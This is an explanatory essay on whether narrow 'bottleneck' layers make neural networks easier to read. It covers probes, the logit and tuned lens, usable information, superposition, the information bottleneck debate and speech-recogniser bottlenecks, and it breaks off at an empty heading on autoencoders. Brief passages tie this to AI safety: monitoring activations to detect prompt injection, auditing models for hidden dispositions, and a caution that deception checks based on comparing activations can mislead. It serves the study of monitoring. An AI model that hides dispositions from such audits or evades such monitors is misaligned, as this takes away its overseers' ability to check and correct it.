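# Bottleneck layers as places to read and audit neural networks

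## What a bottleneck is and what it means to read one

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the numbers before it. Engineers choose how the network trains but not what the intermediate numbers come to represent, which interpretability research tries to find out afterwards. A bottleneck, loosely, is a place where a lot of information has to pass through a small space. If everything a network uses has to pass through one such place, a researcher could inspect it and leave the other layers alone. But the word covers several quite different arrangements, and this reasoning works for only some of them.

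Part of the interest comes from AI safety, where people want to read a model's internals for monitoring and auditing. Monitoring means watching a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce for a given input, while the model runs. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) did something similar, using the intermediate layers of language models to detect prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model processes), often with near-perfect accuracy. Auditing means investigating a model for hidden dispositions, usually before release.

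### A small network and a large one

Suppose a network predicts rain from four readings: temperature, humidity, air pressure and wind speed.

```
readings (4) → A (6) → B (2) → C (6) → chance of rain
```

The figures in brackets are widths, the number of values in each layer. The network computes A by multiplying the readings by a table of weights, adding constants and setting negative results to zero. It computes B and C the same way, each from the layer before it. On one morning, the activations at B might be (2, 1).

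A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction among the activations, so neither of the two numbers in B has to mean anything by itself. For example, if the first number minus the second goes up when air pressure is low, then low pressure is a feature and its direction is (1, −1). A layer can also hold more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

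Today's language models are transformers, and their layout is different. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the token's original embedding, which is the vector the model starts from. Each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in:

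hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream at layer l and Fₗ is what that layer computes. The stream's width is the same at every layer and ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers also move information from one position's stream to another's.

### Four things people call a bottleneck

In the weather network, B is a bottleneck layer, meaning that it has far fewer dimensions than the layers around it and that information must pass through it.

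B is also a cut, a set of activations that every path from input to output crosses. But so is A, with six numbers, and so is C, and so are the four readings themselves. Width doesn't come into the definition. In a transformer, the residual streams at any one layer, taken over all token positions together, form a cut too, and an enormous one. (The stream at a single position does not, since attention can carry information around it.)

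Now add one connection, which copies A and adds it to whatever comes out of B:

```
readings (4) → A (6) → B (2) → sum (6) → C (6) → chance of rain
               └─ copy of A ───┘
```

Engineers call this a skip connection. B is as narrow as before, but it is no longer a cut, because wind speed can now travel from A to the sum without appearing in B. A, the sum and C are still cuts. Someone who searches B for wind speed and finds none cannot tell from that whether the forecast depends on it.

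He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the ResNet family of image classifiers in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They built the deeper ResNets from what they named "bottleneck" blocks. A typical block reduces 256 channels (grids of numbers laid over the image) to 64, processes those, and restores 256. He and colleagues narrowed the middle to save computing time, but information doesn't have to pass through it, because a shortcut joins the two wide ends and carries the input across unchanged.

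Other systems consist of separate modules that exchange information through a channel called the module interface. For example, one network might process satellite pictures and pass three numbers to a second network that makes the forecast. Whether the interface is a cut depends on what else the second network receives. If it also gets the raw pictures, someone reading only the three numbers can miss information that affects the forecast, just as someone reading only B could after the skip connection was added.

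A functional bottleneck is a small subset of representations that certain computations depend on, inside layers that are not themselves narrow. It is harder to spot because no wiring diagram shows it, and only experiments can find it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found layers that write features into small subspaces of the residual stream for later layers to read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a much broader claim about a small privileged set of representations, which its researchers located with a method called the Jacobian lens. When they suppressed the set, the model struggled with complex internal reasoning, but according to Anthropic, which did the research, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts. The set is small in the sense that few of its directions are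 strongly active at any one time, though together they may span the whole residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues use the word in another way. They call an activation a "bottleneck activation" if it has fewer dimensions than the activations before and after it. Their main example is the residual stream, which is a wide cut in the vocabulary used here. The transformer's MLP layers, which process each position separately, typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and the same is true of the neurons above. Elhage and colleagues expect such activations to be "unusually challenging to interpret", whereas the appeal of bottlenecks is the hope that they will be easier to interpret.

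### Ways of reading

The commonest tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. A linear probe on layer k computes

f(hₖ) = softmax(W hₖ + b)

where hₖ is the layer's activations, W and b are the probe's own weights and constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In the weather network, a probe for low pressure might take the first number in B minus the second as its score. For (2, 1) that score is 1, which softmax turns into a probability of about 73%.

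High accuracy from a probe can be misleading in two ways. First, the probe can do the work itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) records the worry that larger probes "learn the task", and notes that they also need more training data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised. They randomised the labels, trained the probe again, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. The difference, called selectivity, tends to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones, which suggests that nonlinear probes get some of their accuracy by memorising. Second, the activations can contain a property that the network doesn't use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can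 conclude from the presence of information.

Language models allow a second kind of reading, translation into words. A model already contains a matrix, call it U, that converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies U early:

logit lens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) · U

LayerNorm is a rescaling step the model already performs. The logit lens requires no training and no choice of property in advance, and *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) extended it to newer models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. But it assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and often they don't. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21. Their tuned lens first passes the stream through a learned map for that layer, so that LayerNorm(hₗ)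 becomes LayerNorm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ), with Aₗ and bₗ trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. This produced sensible predictions in those earlier layers too. The logit lens had missed information in those layers, and anyone who ranks layers by how readable they seem could make the same mistake.

Researchers can also try to reconstruct the input from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio describe work on image networks that uses gradient descent to search for a natural-looking image that would produce the same activations. The layer has discarded whatever the search fails to recover. They remark that the final layers can lose a surprising amount of detail. In the weather network, many different mornings would give (2, 1) at B, and B has lost the differences between them.

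None of these readings shows that the network uses the information found. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. Ablation removes a component or a direction. Removing the direction (1, −1) from (2, 1) leaves (1.5, 1.5), and the low-pressure probe now returns 50% on every morning. If the forecasts don't change, the network wasn't using that direction. Swapping is a stricter test, in which the researcher puts a stormy morning's value into a calm morning's run. If the network uses that value, the forecast should move towards rain by about as much as the storm would have moved it.

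In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied ablation to language models by removing properties such as part of speech from the representations and measuring the change in word prediction. Belinkov reports that removing a property that probes decoded well did not necessarily make word prediction much worse. Another group in his review nudged activations along a probe's gradient and improved a model's performance on examples that test subject-verb agreement. So probes sometimes find features that the model uses, but only an intervention can show whether a particular feature is one of them.

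### The first layer-by-layer comparison

Alain and Bengio's paper is the starting point for comparing layers because they fitted probes at many depths of one network, all with the same target. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the target was the class. Their best-documented case is ResNet-50, the 50-layer network built from He and colleagues' bottleneck blocks. They placed a probe after each of its sixteen additions, where the shortcut has rejoined the main path, so the probes read wide cuts and never the blocks' narrow middles.

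| Channels | Blocks | Probe error, first block | Probe error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 2,048 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Error fell almost without interruption as depth increased. The classes became more linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in the space of activations separated them more accurately. The same happened in Inception v3, another image classifier, after about two weeks of training. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because the training objective applies directly only to the last layer.

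The later layers gave better answers even though no layer can carry more information about the photograph than the layer before it. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Alain and Bengio explain that networks produce computationally useful representations, and that usefulness is different from information content. They print the raw bytes of a lion photograph beside the picture. The bytes contain more information, but nobody would quickly recognise the lion from them.

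To keep the probes manageable, Alain and Bengio averaged each ResNet-50 channel over the image, so the probes on the first blocks had 256 inputs and those on the last had 2,048. Some of the improvement could come from the extra inputs, but probably not most of it. Error also falls within every row of the table, where the width is constant, and it doesn't fall when the width doubles from 512 to 1,024 channels (0.76 before, 0.77 after). For Inception v3, they instead gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen features, but one layer had about 4,000 to choose from and another had 426,320. They concede that there was no simple fair solution.

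Two smaller experiments with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, bear on bottlenecks more directly. In a small network with random, untrained weights, probe error still dropped from 8% to 2% over the first few layers, so a layer can be readable without having learned anything. The other network had 128 layers and a skip connection over the whole first half. It trained successfully. The probes then showed, as the network's error rate could not have, that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, although its weights weren't zero.

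### Three tests, and what makes a comparison fair

The place being read is complete if everything relevant to the behaviour in question passes through it. A cut is complete by construction. Elsewhere, one can check for completeness by holding the activations at that place fixed while changing the input. In the weather network with the skip connection, if we fix B at (2, 1) and the forecast still changes when we increase the wind, some information about the wind is bypassing B. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, because the raw input is always complete.

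Legibility is how easily a person or a simple tool can extract what a place in the network represents. It depends on the tool and on the property being extracted, as results from applying the logit lens to GPT-Neo showed.

Causal use means that the network relies on what the reader found. Belinkov cites an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues that separates causal use from legibility. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover the property afterwards.

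Comparing two layers on these tests requires holding constant the model, the probes' training data, the probes' capacity and the measure. Depths within one network are easy to compare, but a network with a narrow layer and a network without one have different weights everywhere, and often different training data. In 2021 Belinkov found few experiments that train different architectures on the same dataset, and he wanted more. The probes need the same kind and amount of data, because a small training set will lower the score of the layer whose probe has more weights to fit. They also need the same capacity, which depends on the number of inputs and on whether the probe is linear or nonlinear. Several studies found that the ranking of representations held up under different probes, but Belinkov warns that it can flip when the measure is selectivity instead of accuracy.

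The probe's target matters at least as much. Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the same classes that the network was trained to output. Their curve gives no reason to think that the last layer is also the best place to find information the classifier doesn't need, such as the angle of the light. Belinkov notes that earlier work on language models found that lower layers mainly represent local phenomena and higher layers global ones. The best layer to read can therefore depend on the target.

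## Why a narrow layer may be easier or harder to read

A bottleneck layer is appealing because no information can bypass it. Information theory makes this guarantee precise and shows that it has little to do with how narrow the layer is.

### What the data processing inequality guarantees

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(Y) of a quantity Y is the uncertainty about it before anything else is known, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces that uncertainty:

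I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If it rains on half of all mornings, and a reading settles whether it will rain, the reading carries 1 bit about rain.

Let X be a network's input, T the activations at some layer, and Ŷ the output. If X affects Ŷ only through T, the three form a chain, X → T → Ŷ, and the data processing inequality gives

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;T)

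The output cannot carry more information about the input than T does. The same is true for any single property A of the input, because A → X → T → Ŷ is also a chain, so I(A;Ŷ) ≤ I(A;T). If the weather network's forecasts carry 0.3 bits about whether air pressure is low, then layer B carries at least 0.3 bits about it, and if B carries none, neither do the forecasts.

The second case is the useful one for auditing. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan model's decisions reveal an applicant's sex. If T carries no information about sex, the decisions don't either.

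The output can still depend on a property even if the bottleneck T carries no information about that property alone. Suppose a network reports whether two fair coin flips match, and T holds only that answer. T carries no information about either flip alone, but turning over either coin changes the output. To rule out dependence on a property, an auditor would also have to check T for combinations of properties.

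The inequality also requires T to be a cut, whatever its width. If a skip connection carries a copy of A around B, the output can contain information that B lacks.

Narrowness doesn't even cap the amount of information in T, at least on paper. A single real number has endless digits, so it can hold any number of readings. For example, a temperature of 21 and a humidity of 64 fit into the one number 2,614 if their digits alternate. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a layer of two 16-bit numbers holds at most 32 bits, but that is still far more than two yes-or-no answers. (Information that hides in the exact values of a layer meant to hold named concepts is one form of leakage.)

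Narrowness does make a layer more convenient to probe. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has only two weights and a constant to fit on B, so it needs few labelled examples and has little capacity to memorise them. But this only helps if a simple probe can extract the property from B, and mutual information doesn't determine whether one can.

### Information that a reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text. The encrypted and plain versions therefore carry the same mutual information about whatever one wants to predict, even though only the plain version is useful in practice.

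They propose measuring information relative to a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction rules that a particular reader can use. For a layer T and a property Y,

H_V(Y|T) = the smallest average of −log₂ f\[T\](Y) over rules f in V

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

f\[T\](Y) is the probability that rule f gives to the correct answer when given T, and H_V(Y) is the same smallest average for rules that get no input. Usable information is how much better the best available rule predicts Y when given T. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule, and it is proportional to the share of variance explained if V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise.

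The two coins show how usable information differs from mutual information. Let T hold both coins as 0s and 1s, and let the property be whether they match. T determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. Now add a layer that computes whether the coins match and stores the answer as one number. A linear probe can read the answer from this layer almost perfectly, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

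The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, since the new layer contains no information about the match that T didn't. Usable information can increase because the network has already done some of the computation a reader would otherwise have to do. The new layer is half as wide as T, and the match is easier to read from it. But the same narrowing step makes the individual coins unreadable, whereas a linear probe could have read both of them from T.

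*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a property but little linearly usable information about it. In these terms, Alain and Bengio's falling probe errors suggest that linearly usable information about the class increased with depth.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure from samples when layers are large. Xu and colleagues note that estimates from one common estimator of mutual information can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. For usable information, they prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. The bound is looser for richer families V, because flexible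 rules can overfit.

### How strong should the probe be?

Legibility therefore depends on the choice of V, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) describes three positions and adds a fourth.

Alain and Bengio used linear probes, reasoning that a network must make the classes linearly separable for its final layer. Others replied that there is no particular reason to expect earlier layers to store information linearly, so a probe should be as complex as it needs to be to extract all of it. Pimentel and others argued in 2020 that the representations in a model such as BERT contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If so, probing to extract all the information is pointless. John Hewitt and Percy Liang cared instead about how easily the information can be extracted,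 which favours the simplest probe that still performs well.

Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the representations. The "bottleneck" in their principle is the limited ability of that component, which has nothing to do with the width of a layer. They applied the principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. A head scores each pair of words i and j as

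α_ij = (K r_i)ᵀ(Q r_j)

where r_i and r_j are the two words' representations and K and Q are tables of weights. It then turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax. The probe computes exactly this, with new K and Q that the researchers trained to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probability of a tree is proportional to the product of the attention weights along its links.

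An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe extracted the most from a middle layer of each model, with 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It extracted nothing comparable from an untrained model with BERT's architecture. A more restricted probe, whose key and query matrices were forced to be equal, extracted only 23 bits, so a probe weaker than the network component it stands in for can underestimate how much information that component could extract.

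None of BERT's own attention heads, with their trained weights unchanged, produced attention weights that looked much like syntax trees. The heads might represent syntax jointly, but the experiment can't show whether they do. The 28.0 bits are an upper limit on the information a head of this kind could use, and whether BERT causally uses that information remains open.

The principle seems right for asking what a network could do with a layer, but later layers may be able to extract, over several steps, a property that the next layer can't. So for a cut, the strict version of the principle would call for a probe as powerful as the whole remaining network. Someone who wants to monitor a model with little compute, or to have a person understand it, would choose a different V, and a layer can be easy to read under one V and hard to read under the other.

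### Five features in two dimensions

The main argument against narrow layers is that they crowd features together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list x into m dimensions and tries to restore it:

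h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, b is a set of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The training loss gives more weight to errors on important features than to errors on unimportant ones.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, meaning almost always active, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

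Suppose the five features are fog, hail, dust, thunder and frost, stored in that order as vectors of length 1 spaced 72° apart around a circle. A simple reader measures each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features 144° apart. If only fog is active, at strength 1, the reader gets 1 for fog, 0.309 for its neighbours hail and frost, and −0.809 for dust and thunder. A threshold of 0.5 therefore correctly identifies fog as active and the other four as inactive.

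On a morning with both fog and dust at full strength, the readings are these:

| Feature | Direction | True value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0° | 1 | 0.191 |
| Hail | 72° | 0 | 0.618 |
| Dust | 144° | 1 | 0.191 |
| Thunder | 216° | 0 | −0.500 |
| Frost | 288° | 0 | −0.500 |

Fog and dust are both present, but each lowers the other's reading by 0.809, which puts both below the threshold. Each also adds 0.309 to the reading for hail, which is absent, and together they push it above the threshold. The reader therefore reports only hail. With five dimensions, each feature could have a direction at right angles to the others, and all five readings would be correct.

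Fog and dust together produce the activations (0.191, 0.588), and so does hail alone at a strength of 0.618, so even a better decoder couldn't tell them apart. If the layer is a cut, the later layers can't distinguish the two cases either, and the network will behave exactly as it would for hail at that strength. The report "hail" is therefore wrong about the weather but accurate about what the later layers receive, and whether it counts as a failure depends on what the auditor wanted to know.

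Such collisions are rare when features are sparse. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 8% of mornings, compared with about 2% if each is active a twentieth of the time. Some coincidences are also harmless. When neighbours such as fog and hail are both active at full strength, they both read 1.309 and push nothing else above the threshold. The trained network also reduces interference, because a slightly negative b followed by ReLU removes small positive overlaps, such as the 0.309 that fog contributes to hail.

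Elhage and colleagues found that training also affects which features interfere. Features that tended to occur together were at right angles where there was room, while features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. This should reduce errors on ordinary inputs but leave them on combinations of features that were rare in training. That is a problem for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that matter, and the researchers warn that an explanation that holds only for a narrow range of inputs is unlikely to be enough. They also caution against checking for deception by comparing a model's activations with those from known deceptive examples, because unrelated features can overlap enough to look similar.

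How much crowding is tolerable depends on sparsity. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. In various settings, recovering a list of n values, at most k of them non-zero, requires a number of dimensions that grows at least in proportion to k log(n/k). A layer much narrower than its number of features can therefore still be decodable, provided few features are active at once. But the decoders in compressed sensing solve an optimisation problem for every input, and are much more powerful than a linear probe or a single layer of a network.

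Crowding depends on how many features the network stores per dimension, so a narrow layer is not always crowded, and a wide residual stream can be. In the dense case above, the two-dimensional layer had no superposition because the network left out three features. Elhage and colleagues could also remove superposition from their toy models by penalising large activations, but the models then performed worse. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, also changes the degree of superposition.

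That later study used 1,000 features and found that the network tended either to represent a feature almost fully or to leave it out, with more frequent features better represented. If a rare feature is missing from a cut, the output can't depend on it, which helps an auditor. A rare feature that remains in a crowded layer is more of a problem, because the auditor has few examples to train a probe on and there is a lot of interference.

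### Why single units need not mean anything

Naming the units one at a time, another hope for narrow layers, generally doesn't work, even without superposition.

Take layer B of the weather network and suppose, for simplicity, that it lacks the step that sets negative results to zero. On one morning its activations are (2, 1). Now replace the two units with their sum and their difference, which gives (3, 1). This is an invertible mixing, since half the sum of the new numbers is 2 and half their difference is 1. If M is the table that does the mixing and W holds the next layer's weights, we can change W to WM⁻¹, and

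(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

Layer C receives the same input as before, so the forecasts are identical every morning. But the second unit of the new B represents only the low-pressure feature, which neither unit of the old B did. Training on forecasts alone gives no reason to prefer either version.

This problem affects only methods that read units separately. A linear probe avoids it because it can learn to undo M, just as the next layer does. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own directions special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it, and in their experiments units began to respond to several features once the features became sparse enough. Work on disentanglement tries to train a layer so that each unit tracks one factor, such as rotation or lighting.

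### Does training compress layers anyway?

Engineers deliberately build the bottlenecks discussed so far. According to a well-known theory, ordinary training creates something similar in every network by removing irrelevant information from the hidden layers. If that were true, late layers might seem like good places to read, whatever their width.

The theory builds on the information bottleneck method, which Tishby and others introduced in 1999 as a way to summarise X while keeping what matters for predicting Y. The best summary T minimises

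I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where Y is now the correct label and β sets how much prediction counts relative to compression. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested plotting each layer of a network by these two quantities, and proposed that good networks approach the best possible trade-off.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured mutual information in a small network. The input was 12 binary values, which allowed 4,096 patterns, and the hidden layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. The units used tanh, an activation function that flattens out at −1 and 1. To calculate this mutual information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each activation fell into.

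Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in training. The layers first quickly gained information about the label, then spent most of the training time losing information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed compression largely explained how networks avoid overfitting, the failure to carry over what they learned to new examples.

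Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and then changed the activation function to ReLU, which most practical networks used. The compression disappeared from every ReLU layer.

In a network with continuous activations and no noise, the mutual information between input and layer is generally infinite. Any finite figure comes from sorting the activations into bins, which isn't part of the network. With 30 bins, the measured information for one tanh unit is at most about 4.9 bits. As training makes the weights larger, more of the unit's activations end up near −1 or 1, until almost all of them fall into the two outermost bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its active values keep spreading out.

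Saxe and colleagues went on to test the other claims:

- Training on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness, produced about the same compression in tanh networks.
- Some networks generalised well without compressing. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted.
- In a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, information about the irrelevant inputs did fall after an initial rise. But it fell while the network was learning the relevant ones, and total information about the input did not fall.

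The last result supports a weaker version of the theory, in which networks discard information that is irrelevant to the task. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that Saxe and colleagues rejected a universal compression phase but did not rule out compression altogether.

According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an analysis of networks whose activations take a limited set of values, supporters of the theory replied that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". This objection seems weak against the final version of Saxe and colleagues' paper, in which two other estimators gave similar results and the researchers could calculate mutual information exactly for the linear networks after assuming a level of noise.

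Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression with several activation functions that don't flatten out at both ends, though compression was strongest with tanh and appeared only in some runs with ReLU. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. Schwartz-Ziv himself, with Alemi in 2020, found none in idealised networks of infinite width, where mutual information is computable. A 2023 review, *To Compress or Not to Compress*, calls the results inconsistent. It also cites a finding that the measured loss of information is essentially geometric, which would mean that the activations for different inputs are moving closer together.

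Schneider and Prabhushankar (2024), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, trained decoders to reconstruct the input image from a layer at different stages of training, instead of using mutual information. The reconstruction error stayed level at first, then fell, then rose again, including in ReLU networks. The effect was clearest near the output and hard to see near the input. This looks like good evidence that the image becomes harder to recover from late layers as training goes on. The evidence is only about usable information, since a stronger decoder might have recovered more.

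Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, raised a different objection, which doesn't depend on how anyone measures information. In most classification tasks each input has one correct label, and they proved that some of the "optimal" summaries are then trivial. For example, a layer could hold either the correct label or a zero, depending on a coin flip, and no other summary with the same amount of information about the input would predict the label better. They also showed that the layers of an accurate classifier can't trade prediction against compression, because all of them must carry nearly full information about the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task is a partial exception because its labels were deliberately noisy, but the input still nearly determined the label (0.99 bits out of about 1), so the approximate version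 of the result may well apply.

Even if training did compress every layer, the layers wouldn't necessarily be easy to read. Both quantities in the theory stay the same under any invertible transformation, so a layer and a thoroughly scrambled copy of it have the same compression score. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated such layers as equivalent and called the interpretation of single neurons "practically meaningless".

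Compression can also remove information an auditor needs. When the label is a function of the input, the most compressed layer that still predicts perfectly contains only the label. A probe could easily decode the label from that layer, but an auditor could not use the layer to find out why a bank's model refused a loan.

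## What networks built with a narrow layer show

Engineers have built narrow layers into speech recognisers, autoencoders and image classifiers, usually to get compact features or save computation. Few did so to make the networks easier to interpret, but other researchers have since looked at what these layers contain.

### Speech recognisers

In the 2000s, a typical speech recogniser had two parts. One turned each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, and the other, a statistical model, worked out the likely words from those lists. Grézl, Karafiát and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic and Bottle-Neck Features for LVCSR of Meetings*, used a neural network with a bottleneck to produce the lists:

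```
sound (368) → wide layer → bottleneck (25 to 45) → wide layer → phoneme state (135)
```

The network's input summarises about 0.3 seconds of sound. The network learned to recognise three stages of each of 45 phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. After training, Grézl and colleagues discarded everything after the bottleneck and passed the bottleneck's values to the statistical model.

Narrowing the layer had a small cost. With 45 units in the bottleneck the network classified 48.2% of moments correctly, and with 25 units 47.5%, while a network without a bottleneck managed 51.0%. But the recogniser made fewer mistakes when it received the bottleneck values than when it received the other network's output probabilities, compressed to the same size. These are the percentages of words it got wrong:

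| Features | 25 numbers | 35 numbers | 45 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck values | 27.3 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| Output probabilities | 28.9 | 27.9 | 27.3 |

A standard set of 39 hand-designed features gave an error rate of 28.7%. Grézl and colleagues had no separate recordings for tuning, so they tuned every version on the test recordings. This probably makes all the error rates a little too low, but it should affect the comparison between them less.

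Their explanation is that the statistical model distinguishes versions of a phoneme by the sounds around it, while the output probabilities cover only the phonemes themselves, so the bottleneck can hold more of the information needed to tell these versions apart. In the terms of the last section, the bottleneck had more usable information for the statistical model. It is also complete with respect to the network's classifications, because it is a cut. The best version of the full recogniser, which got 24.9% of words wrong, also received the hand-designed features by a separate route, so the bottleneck was not a cut in that system.

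A statistical model can use a bottleneck's activations even if they mean nothing to a person. In *Exploring how phone classification neural networks learn phonetic information*, Bai, Weber and colleagues (2018) examined whether people could make sense of them too. Their networks classified moments of speech from TIMIT, a labelled collection of recordings, into 49 phones, a slightly finer division of speech sounds. One network had a bottleneck of nine units between two layers of 512. Another had a bottleneck of only two units, so the researchers could plot its activations directly.

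In that plot, most kinds of sound had their own region. Vowels were at the upper left, nasals such as *m* at the upper right, strong fricatives such as *s* at the lower left, and silence at the lower right. The vowels were arranged much as they are in the chart phoneticians use. Their vertical position followed the height of the tongue, and their horizontal position followed how far forward it is. Among the plosives, however, the vertical axis separated *b*, *d* and *g*, which use the voice, from *p*, *t* and *k*, which don't.

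The same unit tracks tongue height in vowels and voicing in plosives, so its value alone doesn't show which of the two it is tracking. Someone who reads both units in the layer can first identify the kind of sound and then interpret the position within the region for that kind.

Bai and colleagues also froze the trained weights and searched for the bottleneck values that would make the network most confident of each phone. Most of these values were close to the phone's average position in real recordings. This is good evidence that the later layers use these positions to identify phones, because they receive only those two numbers. But they give no accuracy figure for the two-unit network, so it isn't clear how much the narrow layer reduced accuracy.

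The wide layers also had phonetic structure. Bai and colleagues projected each 512-unit layer of the network with the nine-unit bottleneck onto two dimensions, using the phone labels to find the directions that best separate the phones. Vowels, strong fricatives and silence formed the corners of a triangle, which was sharper in the layer after the bottleneck than in the layer before it. The team saw the same triangle in every hidden layer wider than about 30 units in networks of this design. A two-unit layer, however, lets a person see the phonetic structure without a projection or labels.

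All these networks were trained on phoneme or phone labels, which may matter more than their narrow layers. In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) studied DeepSpeech2, which was trained without such labels and has no narrow layer. It is an end-to-end recogniser, a single network that turns sound into letters. Belinkov and Glass trained probes on its layers to predict which of 60 phones was sounding. Always guessing the most common phone would have been right 7.25% of the time.

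Probe accuracy improved after the first layer and dropped sharply after the second. It then rose through the recurrent layers, which pass information along the recording, to 33.67% at the fifth of seven, before falling again. All seven recurrent layers have 1,760 units, so their width can't explain the rise or the fall. Belinkov and Glass suggest that the top layers keep less local detail and more of the longer-range information that spelling requires. They contrast this with earlier work on networks trained to recognise phones, whose representation of phones kept improving towards the output. That earlier work matches Alain and Bengio's result for image classes, where the probes also predicted what the network was trained to predict.

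DeepSpeech2's first two layers each halve the number of time steps, so the probes on later layers had about a quarter as many training examples. The general pattern still held when Belinkov and Glass ran the network without this halving.

Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of narrowness, because their networks differ in depth, design and training target. But the DeepSpeech2 results suggest that the neat layout in Bai and colleagues' bottleneck is due in large part to the phone labels. *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Belinkov, Ali and Glass, 2019) later extended the comparison to letters and to the ways the mouth produces sounds.

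### Autoencoders

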